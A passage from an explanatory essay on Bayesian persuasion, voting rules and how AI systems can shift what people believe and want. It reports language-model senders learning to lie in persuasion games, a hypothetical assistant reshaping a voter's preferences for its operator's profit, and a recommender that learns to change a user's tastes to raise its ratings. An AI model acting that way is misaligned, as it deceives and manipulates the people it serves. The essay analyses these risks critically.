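If the prosecutor could rewrite the report after seeing the result, he would report "flagged" every time, the judge would ignore him, and convictions would fall from 60% to zero. Frechette (2017) presented a laboratory design in which the sender is only partly bound by the rule she announces. She announces a rule, learns the state and may then secretly revise her choice. The receiver's message comes from the announced rule with a known probability, and otherwise from the revised choice.

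Under this design, suppose the prosecutor's announced rule holds 80% of the time and he flags everybody otherwise. He can compensate by announcing a stricter test that flags 2/7 of innocent defendants instead of 3/7. He still flags 3/7 of them overall and keeps his 60% conviction rate. This works as long as the announced rule holds at least 4/7 of the time (about 57%). Below that, the secret revisions alone flag more than 3/7 of innocent defendants, so the judge never convicts.

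*Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) splits commitment into three promises: the sender will fix a rule before the game starts, tell the receiver honestly what it is, and follow it. Reputation can support these promises when the parties deal with each other repeatedly, and so can an institution, such as a school with a grading policy. Someone talking to a commercial chatbot often has none of these promises, because she can't see the operator's instructions or the conversations with other users that would show how the chatbot behaves overall. If she reasons as the models assume, she should treat its advice as cheap talk. If she instead assumes that its rule is fair, she is worse off than the judge, because a prosecutor whose judge assumed this could flag any number of innocent defendants.

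Lin and colleagues also point out that the receiver can ignore the sender, which gives her bargaining power if she can make commitments of her own. The judge gets 70% of cases right with or without the prosecutor's test, so she loses nothing by ignoring it. She could announce that she will disregard any test that flags more than one innocent defendant in seven. By complying, the prosecutor would get 40 convictions instead of none, and the judge would get 90 of 100 cases right. His advantage in the original example therefore comes partly from moving first and partly from controlling the evidence.

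### Three judges, three private messages

Now suppose three judges hear the case and a majority decides. If the prosecutor must give them all the same evidence, he still gets 60%, but he can do better by sending them private messages.

Suppose he commits to the following rule. If the defendant is guilty, he tells all three judges "convict". If the defendant is innocent, then with probability 9/14 he tells two randomly chosen judges "convict" and the third "acquit", and with probability 5/14 he tells all three "acquit". Each judge knows the rule but sees only her own message.

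Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the prosecutor sends "convict" to three judges in each of those cases, for 90 messages. In 45 of the 70 innocent cases, the prosecutor sends "convict" to two judges, for another 90. A "convict" message is therefore right half the time, and a judge who receives one is willing to follow it. The court convicts 30 guilty people and 45 innocent ones, or 75% of all defendants.

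Private messages produce more convictions because the prosecutor can mislead a bare majority of judges instead of all of them. Each true message lets him send one misleading message, for a total of 90. A public message misleads all three judges for every innocent person convicted, so 90 misleading messages produce 30 wrongful convictions. Private messages need to mislead only two judges each time, so they produce 45. In larger courts, he needs to mislead a smaller share of the judges. With nine judges, he needs only five at a time and can convict 84% of defendants. The rate approaches 90% as the number of judges grows.

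A modest leak can undo this. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) studies senders whose channels are neither fully public nor fully private, and notes that when one receiver also gets another's information, the sender is limited in how far it can set their beliefs against each other. Suppose the second of the three judges can read the first judge's messages. The first judge will vote to convict only if at least half the defendants in those cases are guilty. If she votes to acquit, a conviction needs the vote of the second judge, who knows how the first is voting and applies the same test to the remaining cases. Together they can wrongly convict no more people than there are guilty defendants, so the conviction rate drops back to 60%. In a court of nine, one such leak would matter much less, and the prosecutor could still convict at least 78% of defendants.

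| Arrangement (100 defendants, 30 guilty) | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted |
|---|---|---|
| No investigation | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect test | 30 | 0 |
| One judge, or several who see the same evidence | 30 | 30 |
| Three judges, private messages | 30 | 45 |
| Three judges, one of whom also reads another's messages | 30 | 30 |
| Nine judges, private messages | 30 | 54 |

The 75% also depends on each judge voting on her own message alone. A more careful judge would ask when her vote decides the case. If the other two follow their messages, it does so only when exactly one of them votes to convict. That never happens when the defendant is guilty, because then all three judges receive "convict". It happens when he is innocent and the prosecutor has sent "convict" to her and one colleague. Her vote therefore matters only when convicting is wrong, so she should acquit, and the scheme fails.

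The prosecutor can also manipulate a judge who considers when her vote would be decisive, if he knows she reasons this way. Suppose he sends "convict" to two randomly chosen judges when the defendant is guilty. When the defendant is innocent, he sends it to all three judges 99% of the time and to only one judge the other 1%. Any judge who doesn't receive "convict" receives "acquit". A judge who receives "convict" now casts the deciding vote only if the defendant is guilty, so she convicts. A judge who receives "acquit" casts it only in the rare innocent case, so she acquits. The court convicts more than 99% of defendants. The rule would fail against judges who look only at their own messages, because when a judge receives "convict", the defendant is guilty only about 22% of the time. The sender therefore needs to know how his audience reasons as well as what it believes.

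### Voters who want different things

*Persuading Voters* (2019) treats a public message as a special case of private messaging in which every voter hears the same thing. A sender who can message voters privately therefore never does worse than one who must tell them all the same thing, provided the voters know which rule he follows. The best private scheme is also easier to compute. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) reports proofs that, when a candidate needs a fixed number of votes, a computer can find the best private scheme quickly even in large elections. Finding a public scheme that comes within any fixed factor of the best is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every large case. The difficulty of the calculation therefore protects voters from the best public scheme but not from the best private one.

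Public messages can still exploit voters who disagree. The same paper counts 2016 work by Ricardo Alonso and Odilon Câmara among the first to apply Bayesian persuasion to voting. *Irrationality as a mean of regularization in Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) computes an example in which three voters would otherwise all vote No, but a sender can always win over two of them by sending one of three messages.

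A contractor proposes a project that is equally likely to be a new roof, a new kitchen or a new garden. Three residents vote on it, and each wants a different one. A resident gains 10 if the project is the one she wants and loses 6 otherwise. Without more information, each expects to lose about 0.67, so all three would vote No. The contractor knows which project it is, and truthfully rules out one of the other two, chosen at random. If he rules out the garden, the residents who want the roof and the kitchen each see an even chance of getting their choice. Each now expects to gain 2, so the proposal passes by two votes to one.

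The proposal passes whatever the sender announces. Although every statement is true and all three residents hear it and reason correctly, each loses 0.67 on average compared with never having heard from him. If the rule required all three votes, no announcement could pass the proposal, because a resident votes Yes only if she puts at least a 37.5% chance on her own project, and three such chances add up to more than 100%.

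### Language models as senders

In these examples the messages are single words and the sender calculates the best rule. Researchers have begun to test whether language models find similar strategies in ordinary prose.

In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) had language models play both sides of three textbook games. The first was the courtroom game. In the second, a professor recommends students to a company, and a third of the students are strong. The company gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 from any hire. In theory, the professor should recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones, which gets two thirds of all students hired. In the third game, police announce which stretches of road they patrol, and drivers decide where to speed.

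Li and colleagues gave each side a pool of writing instructions, such as to take a positive tone, instead of retraining the models. A language model repeatedly proposed new instructions that would do better against the other side's current mix. To model the sender's commitment to its strategy, they copied the key parts of its instructions into the receiver's. After about ten rounds, the gain that either side could still make by switching strategy had fallen to roughly 0.1 when messages were sorted into two types to match the theory. The senders learned to describe strong students accurately and to describe some weak ones as strong.

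That last behaviour is lying, which the prosecutor's test does not involve. The prosecutor in the experiment also chose which existing evidence to show, instead of designing an investigation as in the original. The experiment therefore mixes persuasion by committed rules with deception and selective disclosure. When Li and colleagues removed the step that showed the receiver the sender's instructions, the rate of lying hardly changed, although in theory persuasion should fail without commitment. They suggest that reputation may have built up over repeated play. The receiving model may also have believed the letters whether or not it had seen the instructions.

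Senders using an ordinary aligned model, which had safety training to make it helpful and honest, became fully honest about strong students, guilty defendants and patrolled roads. Senders using a version of Llama without that training did not always do so. When the same sender and receiver played several rounds and the receiver could remember earlier ones, the sender began fairly honest, found that deception benefited it, and settled at a low rate of deception after the receiver retaliated.

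Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used a setting closer to everyday argument. They took 475 contested claims from existing collections of human debates and had one model argue for each claim to another. The receiver, a small open model called Llama-3.1-8B, gave its view on a seven-point scale before and after each argument.

Hardly any sender moved the receiver with a single message. DeepSeek-R1, the most persuasive, gained 0.23 points on average, and GPT-4o gained 0.06. Over three rounds, the gains rose to 1.27 for DeepSeek-R1, 1.04 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.62 for GPT-4o, though newer models have since surpassed all three. Cheng and You also trained a much smaller model by rewarding it whenever it shifted the receiver. Training raised its three-round gain from 0.21 to 0.38, and from 1.34 to 1.67 against a Mistral model not used in training.

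The choice of receiver mattered more than the training. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved the Mistral model by 1.48 points, more than six times as far as it moved Llama. Cheng and You acknowledge that such receivers do not reason perfectly. A rational receiver's belief cannot rise on average, so a sender can exploit only the jumps between one answer and the next. If the seven answers cover roughly equal ranges of belief, exploiting those jumps adds less than one point to the average answer. Gains of 1.27 points and more probably mean that the receivers gave one-sided arguments too much credit.

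Forty-five people checked 149 of the conversations with Llama and generally found that its views changed in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. They were judging Llama's reactions rather than being persuaded themselves, so this evidence is separate from trials on human participants.

### Readers who don't reason like the judge

The prosecutor's design leaves no margin for error about how sure the judge must be to convict. If she convicts only when she is 90% sure, because she thinks it much worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one, he still benefits from persuasion, but he gets only 33% of defendants convicted, including about 3 of every 70 innocent people. If he designs for a judge who needs 80% and she needs 90%, he gets nobody convicted. Robertson finds the same pattern for judges who weigh losses more heavily than gains. The prosecutor benefits even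 when the judge is extremely averse to losses, but only if he doesn't underestimate her aversion. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who doesn't know the prior probability of guilt, facing an experienced judge who does. A sender who must guess has to leave a margin for error, which gives the receiver more information.

In *Information Design with Large Language Models*, Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) model a sender who first chooses a framing, such as a slogan, that shifts the receiver's starting belief in ways that need not follow the rules of probability. The sender then chooses what evidence to reveal, and the receiver updates correctly from the shifted belief.

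In the courtroom example, suppose a phrase makes the judge start from a 40% chance of guilt while the true rate stays at 30%. The prosecutor can now flag 2/3 of innocent defendants, and the judge will convict 77% of all defendants instead of 60%. She thinks half of those she convicts are guilty, but only 39% are. If the phrase raises her starting estimate only to 39% and the prosecutor doesn't adjust the test, a flagged defendant seems just under 50% likely to be guilty, and convictions drop to zero. If he adjusts the test, he still gets convictions in about 75% of cases. Dütting and colleagues prove general versions of both points. Small errors about the effect of framing can be ruinous when the sender can change only the framing, but they do little harm when he can choose the framing and the evidence together. They also prove that when the sender can change only the framing, finding even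 an approximately best one is NP-hard.

Dütting and colleagues then automated the search for framings for a fictional outdoor brand that wanted to sell to fashion-conscious customers. One language model proposed slogans and product descriptions, another estimated what customers would believe after reading them, another checked that the text was sound, and a standard solver worked out which products to discount. Starting from a real company's advertising text, both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 found framings that scored higher, and Claude's gain was larger. To check the estimated beliefs, the researchers showed the original text to 55 people, who compared pairs of product types from the target customer's point of view. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to the participants' answers. The study involved no real purchases, and the higher scores for the new slogans depend on GPT-5.2's estimates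 of what customers would believe.

This kind of slogan changes what people think the product is like. Kamenica and Gentzkow rule out any change to the receiver's payoffs, so none of these models covers an assistant that makes Resident 40 care more about a handsome hall.

### Rival senders

In 2017, Gentzkow and Kamenica extended their model from one sender to several. Suppose a defence lawyer can also order tests and, like the prosecutor, must report the results in full. After the prosecutor's test, the judge faces 60 flagged defendants, half of them guilty. The defence orders a second test that proves guilt in one case and is inconclusive in the other 59. Only 29 of those 59 are guilty, so the judge acquits them all. The prosecutor then has reason to order a further test that separates some of the guilty from the rest.

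As long as the judge is unsure, the side she is leaning against, whether prosecutor or defence, can gain by revealing more. They stop revealing information only when she knows the truth, and she then convicts exactly the 30 who are guilty.

This result depends on the rivals having opposing goals. Two prosecutors would get the same 60 convictions as one, because neither could gain by revealing more. If every company that offers the hall an assistant profits from higher spending, the residents can switch assistants and still never see the report about the sound roof. A rival also needs access to the evidence. A second assistant that favored a low budget could correct Resident 40 only if it had that report and she spoke to it.

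Competition between senders may not correct a judge's faulty reasoning. If framing moves the judge's starting belief, two rival framings may cancel out, or the better writer may win. When nobody can check the messages, the rivals have no test results to reveal, so the judge must weigh their claims against their motives. None of the three experiments with language models tested rival senders, and Li and colleagues list games with several senders and receivers as future work.

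## What happens when messages change the preferences being counted?

The prosecutor and the contractor changed only what people believed. When an assistant changes what a resident wants, a strategyproof rule offers no protection, because she honestly reports her new preference. Using the median can even make it easier for an outsider to move the result.

Suppose the assistant's friendly talk about handsome halls persuades Resident 50 instead of Resident 40. She comes to want 60 and answers 60, and nobody else changes. The median rises from 50 to 60. Under averaging, the same change raises the result by only 1.1, to 51.1, because it is spread over nine people. The median depends on the middle answer, not on how far away the others are. This is why exaggeration fails and why the middle resident is worth persuading.

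We can compare the two rules by the total number of points the assistant must shift people's ideal levels to get each result, if it chooses its targets to keep that total as small as possible.

| Level the assistant wants | Points of change under the median | Points of change under averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 90 |
| 70 | 30 | 180 |
| 80 | 60 | 270 |

To move the median, the assistant must know whom to approach, because raising any other single resident by ten points leaves the median at 50. Under averaging, it can work on whoever is easiest to persuade, since a ten-point rise from anyone raises the average by 1.1. In the hall, the assistant knows whom to approach because it collects the answers. A community that used the median would have good reason to hide the answers from anyone who talks to the residents.

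Averaging can still be manipulated. The assistant could advise the four residents who want more than 50 to answer 100. The average would rise to 61.1, which is closer to what each of the four wants, without any change in anyone's preferences. The same advice has no effect under the median. Which rule is safer therefore depends on whether false answers or changed preferences are the greater risk to the community.

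### Bribery, and why no rule can be influence-proof

Voting theorists study a related problem called bribery, in which an outsider pays voters to change their ballots and looks for the cheapest way to win. Strategyproofness makes bribery a little harder. Under the median, no resident who wants 50 or less will report 60 without payment, so the briber must pay one of them enough to make up for a result ten points further from her ideal. If the ballot is secret, the resident can also take the money and answer honestly. Persuasion avoids both obstacles, because a resident who has come to want 60 will report it without being paid or watched.

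A rule is influence-proof if nobody can change the decision by changing one person's real preferences. Only a rule that ignores everyone's preferences meets this definition. Any nine residents' preferences can be turned into any other nine by changing one resident's at a time. If no single change ever alters the decision, the whole series can't either, so the rule gives the same answer whatever people want. A rule that takes preferences into account must therefore sometimes change its decision when one person's preferences change, and people's answers don't show why their preferences changed.

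A community can still make its decision harder to influence by adding fixed ballots, as in Moulin's family of median rules. If the residents add two permanent ballots at 50, the median of the eleven ballots stays at 50 after the assistant persuades Resident 50. To reach 60, the assistant must now move Resident 40 as well, which takes 30 points of change in total instead of 10. With four permanent ballots, it takes 60. Residents still have no reason to lie. But the extra ballots also block welcome changes. If Resident 50 wanted 60 because she had found that the roof was about to fall in, the decision would still be 50. Whoever chooses 50 as the level to protect also gains lasting influence.

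### Which preferences should count?

Before deciding how much to spend on protection, the community needs to know whether it has lost anything. It can measure how badly a decision fits by adding up the distances between the chosen level and each resident's ideal. Under the original preferences, the total is 200 at a level of 50 and 210 at 60, so 50 is better. Once Resident 50 wants 60, the totals are 210 and 200, so 60 is better by the same margin.

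Moving from 50 to 60 brings four of the other eight residents ten points closer to their ideals and takes the remaining four ten points further away, so their preferences cannot settle the matter. The answer depends on which of several versions of Resident 50 the community listens to.

Counting her earlier preferences makes the assistant's persuasion useless, which is attractive when its operator profits from a higher level. But it also ties people to what they wanted at an arbitrary date. Residents learn, grow older and have children, and a rule that always used last year's preferences would ignore how these things change what they want. A neighbour or an advertisement may also have shaped the earlier preferences, just as the assistant shaped the later ones.

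Counting her later preferences respects the person who has to live with the hall, but it also means judging a successful manipulation by the preferences it produced. Suppose the assistant persuaded all nine residents to want 100 and the community then spent 100. The total distance would be zero, the best possible score, and the operator could cite it as proof of good service. This standard rewards making people want the same thing, regardless of what it is.

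Economists and philosophers often prefer to ask what a person would want if she were fully informed. This test works for the case of the missing engineer's report, but not when a message changes how much she cares about a handsome hall. And if Kanwal and Tran are right about how people form preferences, presenting the same facts in a different order could leave her with a different informed preference.

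A more demanding test is whether she would stand by her new preference after learning how she acquired it, including who profited. She might well be angry and go back to 50. But she might also say that she is glad to care about the hall, whoever started it. She makes that judgement with her new values, and when she still wanted 50, she might have refused the conversations had she known where they would lead. Reflection can expose a trick that depends on secrecy, but it is much weaker against a change that also alters what she thinks on reflection.

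When one adviser talks to one user, this puzzle concerns only the user. In a vote, it also concerns Residents 10 to 40, who must pay for a higher level they never came to want.

### Rulers who shape the majority they need

The assistant in the hall has to win one vote, whereas a government needs majorities year after year and does not know which policies it will want later. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models how such a government would shape public opinion if it could spend resources to change it.

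In each period, a random draw determines which of two possible policies the ruling group, or "elite", prefers. Policy 1 goes through if more than half the public supports it, and policy 0 if less than half does. If the public splits evenly, the elite chooses. The elite gains a fixed benefit whenever its preferred policy goes through. Before the decision, it can pay to shift public support, and large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. Support then stays where the elite left it until somebody pays to move it again.

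Suppose winning a decision is worth 100 to the elite and shifting support by *x* percentage points costs *x*²/4, so the elite would shift support by at most 20 points to win a single decision. Policy 1 has 65% support, and the elite wants it today, but there is an even chance that it will want policy 0 in the next and last period. If the elite does nothing, it wins today at no cost. If it then changes its mind, it must lower support by 15 points to the tie at 50%, which costs 56, so its expected cost is about 28. It does better by spending 6 today to reduce support for its own current policy to 60%. A later reversal then costs only 25, or 12.5 on average, for an expected total of about 19.

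Kunievsky proves the general version: a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split, however long it rules, and once the public is evenly split, the elite keeps it there. The paper treats a society as most polarized when support is at 50%, so the model predicts that a single elite will tend to polarize the public. It does so because a divided public is easy to turn around, not because it values division for its own sake.

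The model leaves the elite's aims open, so its result also covers a government that wants whichever policy best serves the public and needs to bring voters along when circumstances change. The prediction depends much more on uncertainty than on those aims. A ruler that already has the policy it expects to want in future has little reason to spend resources on flexibility.

The pull towards an even split also depends on majority rule, because the elite moves opinion towards the level of support at which the decision flips. If policy 1 needed two-thirds support, the elite would move opinion towards two thirds for the same reason.

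### What cheaper persuasion changes

In the model, AI makes opinion cheaper to shift and makes it easier to predict which policy the elite will want later. In the computed solutions for a single elite, better prediction weakens the pull towards an even split when the elite already has the policy it expects to want, and strengthens it when the elite expects to reverse today's policy. Kunievsky concludes that cheaper persuasion makes a single elite polarize the public faster, but the proof changes only the cost of moving opinion today and holds fixed how much the elite values each level of support tomorrow. In the example, if persuasion costs half as much today only, the elite reduces support to 57.5% instead of 60%. If it costs half as much in both periods, the elite chooses 60% again, because a later reversal is also cheaper and the elite has less need to prepare for one today.

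In Kunievsky's computed solutions, the elite also intervenes from a much wider range of starting levels of public support when persuasion costs less. The same happens in the example, where an elite facing 95% support for policy 1 leaves opinion alone at the original cost but reduces support to 80% at a ninth of that cost.

A rival can reverse the direction in which a ruler moves public opinion. Kunievsky adds a second elite that always wants the opposite policy from the first, with the two governing in turn. Suppose support for policy 1 again starts at 65%, and elite A is in office and wants policy 1. Elite B governs next and will pay up to 100 to get its way, which is enough to shift opinion by 20 points. If A leaves support at 65%, B can get whichever policy it wants, and A gets nothing in the second period. If A spends 6 to *raise* support to 70%, reversing the majority would cost B as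 much as it would gain, so B leaves opinion alone. A then has an even chance of getting its way in the second period, and that chance is worth 50. Kunievsky calls such a position a semi-lock. A lone ruler starting from 65% would have moved support to 60%.

Cheaper persuasion moves the semi-lock further from an even split. At a quarter of the original price, B could afford to shift support by 40 points, so A must raise it to 90% to be safe, which costs 39 and is still worthwhile. At a ninth of the price, B could afford to shift support by 60 points, so even unanimous support for A would not be safe. With only two periods, A then leaves opinion where it is. Over a long horizon, opinion converges on an even split in Kunievsky's computed solutions with cheap persuasion, because neither side can lock the other out and both want a public that is easy to move. When rivals compete, falling costs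 may therefore produce more public agreement at first and less later.

| Setting | Where the ruling elite moves opinion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One elite, short or endless rule | Towards an even split, or nowhere | Proof |
| One elite, cheaper persuasion | Further towards an even split, from more starting points | Proof if only today's cost falls, otherwise computed examples |
| Two rivals, two periods | Nowhere, to an even split, or to a semi-lock | Proof |
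| Two rivals, long horizon | Towards more or less division, depending on costs, stakes and uncertainty | Computed examples |

These results are about incentives, and Kunievsky does not test them on data. The public in the model has no reasons for its views and never resists persuasion. The elite out of office says nothing until it takes office, which seems unrealistic for any country with an opposition press. Polarization here means only an even split on one yes-or-no question, and people who are evenly split may still be friendly to each other. Kunievsky also leaves out the harm that division does, so the model cannot be used to judge whether people end up better or worse off.

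### The case for changing minds before a vote

Kunievsky's elites treat public opinion as something to buy, while theorists of deliberative democracy have a friendlier view of how preferences change. They think a vote should follow reasoned, well-informed discussion among equals, which would be pointless if it could never change anyone's preferences. *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, a review of this debate by List (2017), quotes Jon Elster's summary of the most ambitious version, in which politics should aim to change preferences through public debate instead of merely adding them up. Rational discussion would then tend to make everyone agree, and no voting rule would be necessary.

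List thinks this is too optimistic, because hardly any real organisation decides by consensus. He also rejects the opposite view, that discussion almost never changes anyone's mind, and settles on a model in which people first talk and then vote.

Discussion and voting can help each other. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy*, set out the impossibility theorems about voting, including Gibbard and Satterthwaite's, and argued that discussion can create the conditions under which voting works anyway. In a critical comment the following year, Jonathan Aldred agreed that much of the conflict between the two fields was illusory.

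Single-peaked preferences are one such condition, and discussion can produce them without making people agree. Suppose a third of a town ranks its energy options coal, gas, wind. Another third ranks them gas, wind, coal, and the last third wind, coal, gas. Two thirds prefer coal to gas, two thirds prefer gas to wind, and two thirds prefer wind to coal, so every option loses to another. Now suppose discussion leads everyone to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness, with coal at the cheap, dirty end, wind at the clean, expensive end and gas in between. The people who like wind best would then probably put gas ahead of coal. Gas would beat both alternatives, although nobody's first choice had changed. If everyone's preferences fit this line, nobody can gain by misreporting them under the median rule.

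List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, looked for this effect in Deliberative Polls. Organisers interview a random sample of citizens, send them balanced briefing materials, bring them together for a weekend of small-group discussion and questions to competing experts, and then interview them again. The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted one common ordering of the options. For the three energy groups, that share rose from two thirds before the discussion to 100% after it.

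The share generally rose after deliberation, with larger increases on issues that people had thought little about beforehand and among participants who came out better informed. Agreement about the best option did not generally increase. On this evidence, preference change can improve a collective decision, and undoing it to restore people's earlier preferences would lose that improvement.

But people can come to share an ordering without good arguments. List and colleagues note that people may simply copy the rankings of politicians they identify with, which would make their preferences look just as orderly. An assistant that briefed everyone could have the same effect. If it taught all nine residents to see the hall as a choice between pride and meanness, their answers might fit a single scale perfectly, and the median would work as designed on a question the assistant had framed. Discussion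 that protects the median from lies does not make the middle resident harder to persuade.

List cites David van Mill's objection that free and equal participation in discussion may leave people with preferences that still produce cycles, while rules strict enough to prevent cycles may restrict participants so tightly that the outcome loses its legitimacy.

### The Habermas Machine

Weekends with experts are expensive, and only a few hundred people can take part. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested whether software could do part of the work. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. It works like a mediator who meets each person separately and then proposes a statement that the whole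 group might accept.

Groups of about five people in the United Kingdom discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. A language model drafted 16 candidate statements from these opinions, and a second, smaller model predicted how each person would rank the drafts. The system combined the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, the same rule that Habermolt uses, to choose a winner. It repeated this to produce several statements, which the participants ranked themselves. They then criticised the group's favourite, and the system produced revised versions for a second vote. Each question took about 15 minutes. The researchers had trained both models on earlier participants' ratings, so the system learned to write what people would endorse.

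In one experiment, the researchers paid a member of each group a bonus for writing statements that the group liked better than the machine's. The group preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals. Their statements were shorter on average, but the machine's still won stronger agreement after the researchers controlled for length. In other experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one about two thirds of the time.

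The opinion changes matter more here. Participants rated their position before and after the discussions, and the researchers measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side. The gap widened by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the majority widens it by 40 points, so the average change was roughly equivalent to one person switching sides in every fifth discussion. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

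A comparison group read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change, so something in the mediated process moved people beyond learning what the others thought. The people who most endorsed the final statement also moved most towards the views their group had started with, as one would expect if the statement helped them understand each other. The effect may not depend on the mediator being an AI, since an exploratory analysis found that opinions converged in a similar way when the human mediator's statement won.

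The researchers also checked whether the machine neglected minority opinions. The first statements gave these opinions a weight of 0.29, matching the minority's average share of the groups, 29%. The weight rose to 0.36 after participants criticized the statements. Opinions still moved unevenly, with the majority side growing in 29 to 32% of discussions and the minority side in 20 to 26%. The extra weight after criticism helps dissenters, but it might also give participants a reason to exaggerate their criticisms. The experiments give little idea of how often people would do this, because nothing was at stake beyond the wording of a statement.

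### Did the mediator push?

The hardest findings to interpret come from a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to be representative of the United Kingdom. All its groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them opinion moved the same way across groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence was weaker for the other three, which concerned national pride, the minimum wage and net zero emissions. Views on Brexit didn't move.

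Tessler and colleagues see this as groups reasoning their way to a shared view. A more sceptical explanation is that the system, which wrote the statements for every group, nudged them all in the same direction. To test this, the researchers measured how often the system's statements leaned further towards agreeing with the question's position than the group's middle opinion did. Groups that saw more such statements did not shift significantly further towards agreement.

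This is only limited reassurance. The estimated relationship was positive, and with so few groups a modest effect could have gone undetected. The measure also reduces each statement to a position between yes and no, so it would miss a mediator that influenced people through which reasons it included. In all five cases opinion moved towards agreeing with the position as worded, and no group in the assembly deliberated without the machine, so people may simply have become more willing to agree.

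An AI system can also improve a conversation without changing anyone's position. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive online discussion an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages, which the person could accept, edit or ignore. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but their policy positions stayed the same. The Habermas Machine did change people's positions, perhaps because, unlike this assistant, it was designed to find common ground.

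The wording of a question can also sway people, even before a mediator writes anything. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, count sensitivity to wording among the weaknesses of ordinary polls. In the Habermas Machine experiments, a language model wrote most of the questions from the researchers' examples, and the researchers vetted the questions, but none of the seven experiments compared two wordings of the same question. In the hall, a slanted question could push every answer the same way, and neither the median nor the average would correct it, just as neither corrected the default that the residents' agents shared.

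### Who takes part, and who can object

The 2026 paper defends the system's use of rankings, which limits one kind of lying. An earlier version predicted how strongly each person would like a statement and added up the strengths, which invites people to exaggerate, as the rhyme-lover did when rating chatbot responses. Rankings remove that opportunity, though not the incentives to lie that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem describes. The choice of rule also lets designers decide openly how much weight minorities get. The paper does not cover how the system gathers opinions, which is the stage at which the assistant in the hall acted.

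People may also decline to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which participants were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were already sceptical of the technology. Their absence can shift a decision as much as persuasion can. If Residents 20 and 30 distrust the assistant and stay home, the median of the remaining seven answers is 60, the same level the assistant reached by persuading Resident 50.

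Critics of the Habermas Machine object to its goal as well as its accuracy. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reviews several of these critics. Volpe argues that Habermas never meant discussion to be steered towards consensus, and that training a system to maximise agreement may undermine people's freedom to work things out for themselves. Others argue that the choice of what to optimise is political, and that such systems replace political action with polished text. Tessler and colleagues (2024) address part of this criticism by pointing out that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, so a high rating need not mean that everyone has come to think alike.

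Zaghouani's remedy is to let participants contest how the system represents them. Each synthesis would include a line naming the conflicts it leaves unresolved. Software would trace every clause to the contributions behind it, partly by removing a contribution and checking whether the clause still appears. Participants could challenge a limited number of clauses per round, with a higher limit for those whose views are poorly represented, and humans would have the final say and a right of veto. The design has an evaluation plan but no results yet.

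In the hall, these safeguards would detect an assistant that misquoted Resident 50, but not the weeks of conversation that changed her mind, because the trace begins with the opinion she submits. By then she wants 60, so she would confirm that the record is correct.

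## Why would an AI system learn to change what people want?

The assistant that changed Resident 50's mind had an operator who profited from a higher budget. A system can also learn to change what people want when nobody asks it to and nobody gains from the particular change. This can happen whenever a system learns from people's ratings and people give higher ratings after their preferences change.

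Suppose an app gives Leo either a book or an evening of short video clips each day, and he rates what he gets. He likes books and rates them 0.6, but he rates clips 0. After a single day of clips, though, his tastes change, and he rates clips 1 from then on. The developer wants satisfied users, so she trains the app to earn the highest total rating.

| Days the app counts | Total rating for books every day | Total rating for clips every day |
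|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 30 | 18 | 29 |

Over two days the app earns more by showing books, but over three days it earns more by showing clips, even though three days of clips are worth 0 by Leo's original preference. Mixing the two doesn't help, since a book on the first day and clips on the other two earn only 1.6.

If the app counts what it earns over *H* days, books earn 0.6*H* and clips earn *H* − 1, so clips earn more whenever *H* is greater than 2.5. A slower change in preferences raises this threshold. If Leo had to sit through ten days of clips before he liked them, clips would earn more only if *H* were greater than 25.

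The app can learn this without a concept of a preference. During training it tries different sequences, partly at random. Sequences that begin with clips end with higher totals, so the training method makes them more likely. The developer sees ratings go up and may conclude that the app is getting better at serving Leo.

### A model in which the judge can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a general model of such cases in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of the states the world can be in, the available actions, a rule for how likely each next state is, and a reward function that scores each step. The agent looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, called the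 optimisation horizon.

Their dynamic-reward version adds a set of cognitive states, written θ. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probabilities of the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state. An action can therefore change the reward function used to evaluate later actions.

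Leo has two cognitive states. Suppose he gives books a reward of 0 once he loves clips. Books every day is then the best policy by his original reward function, and clips every day is the best by his new one. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. More computing power does not help here, because somebody has to decide which reward function counts.

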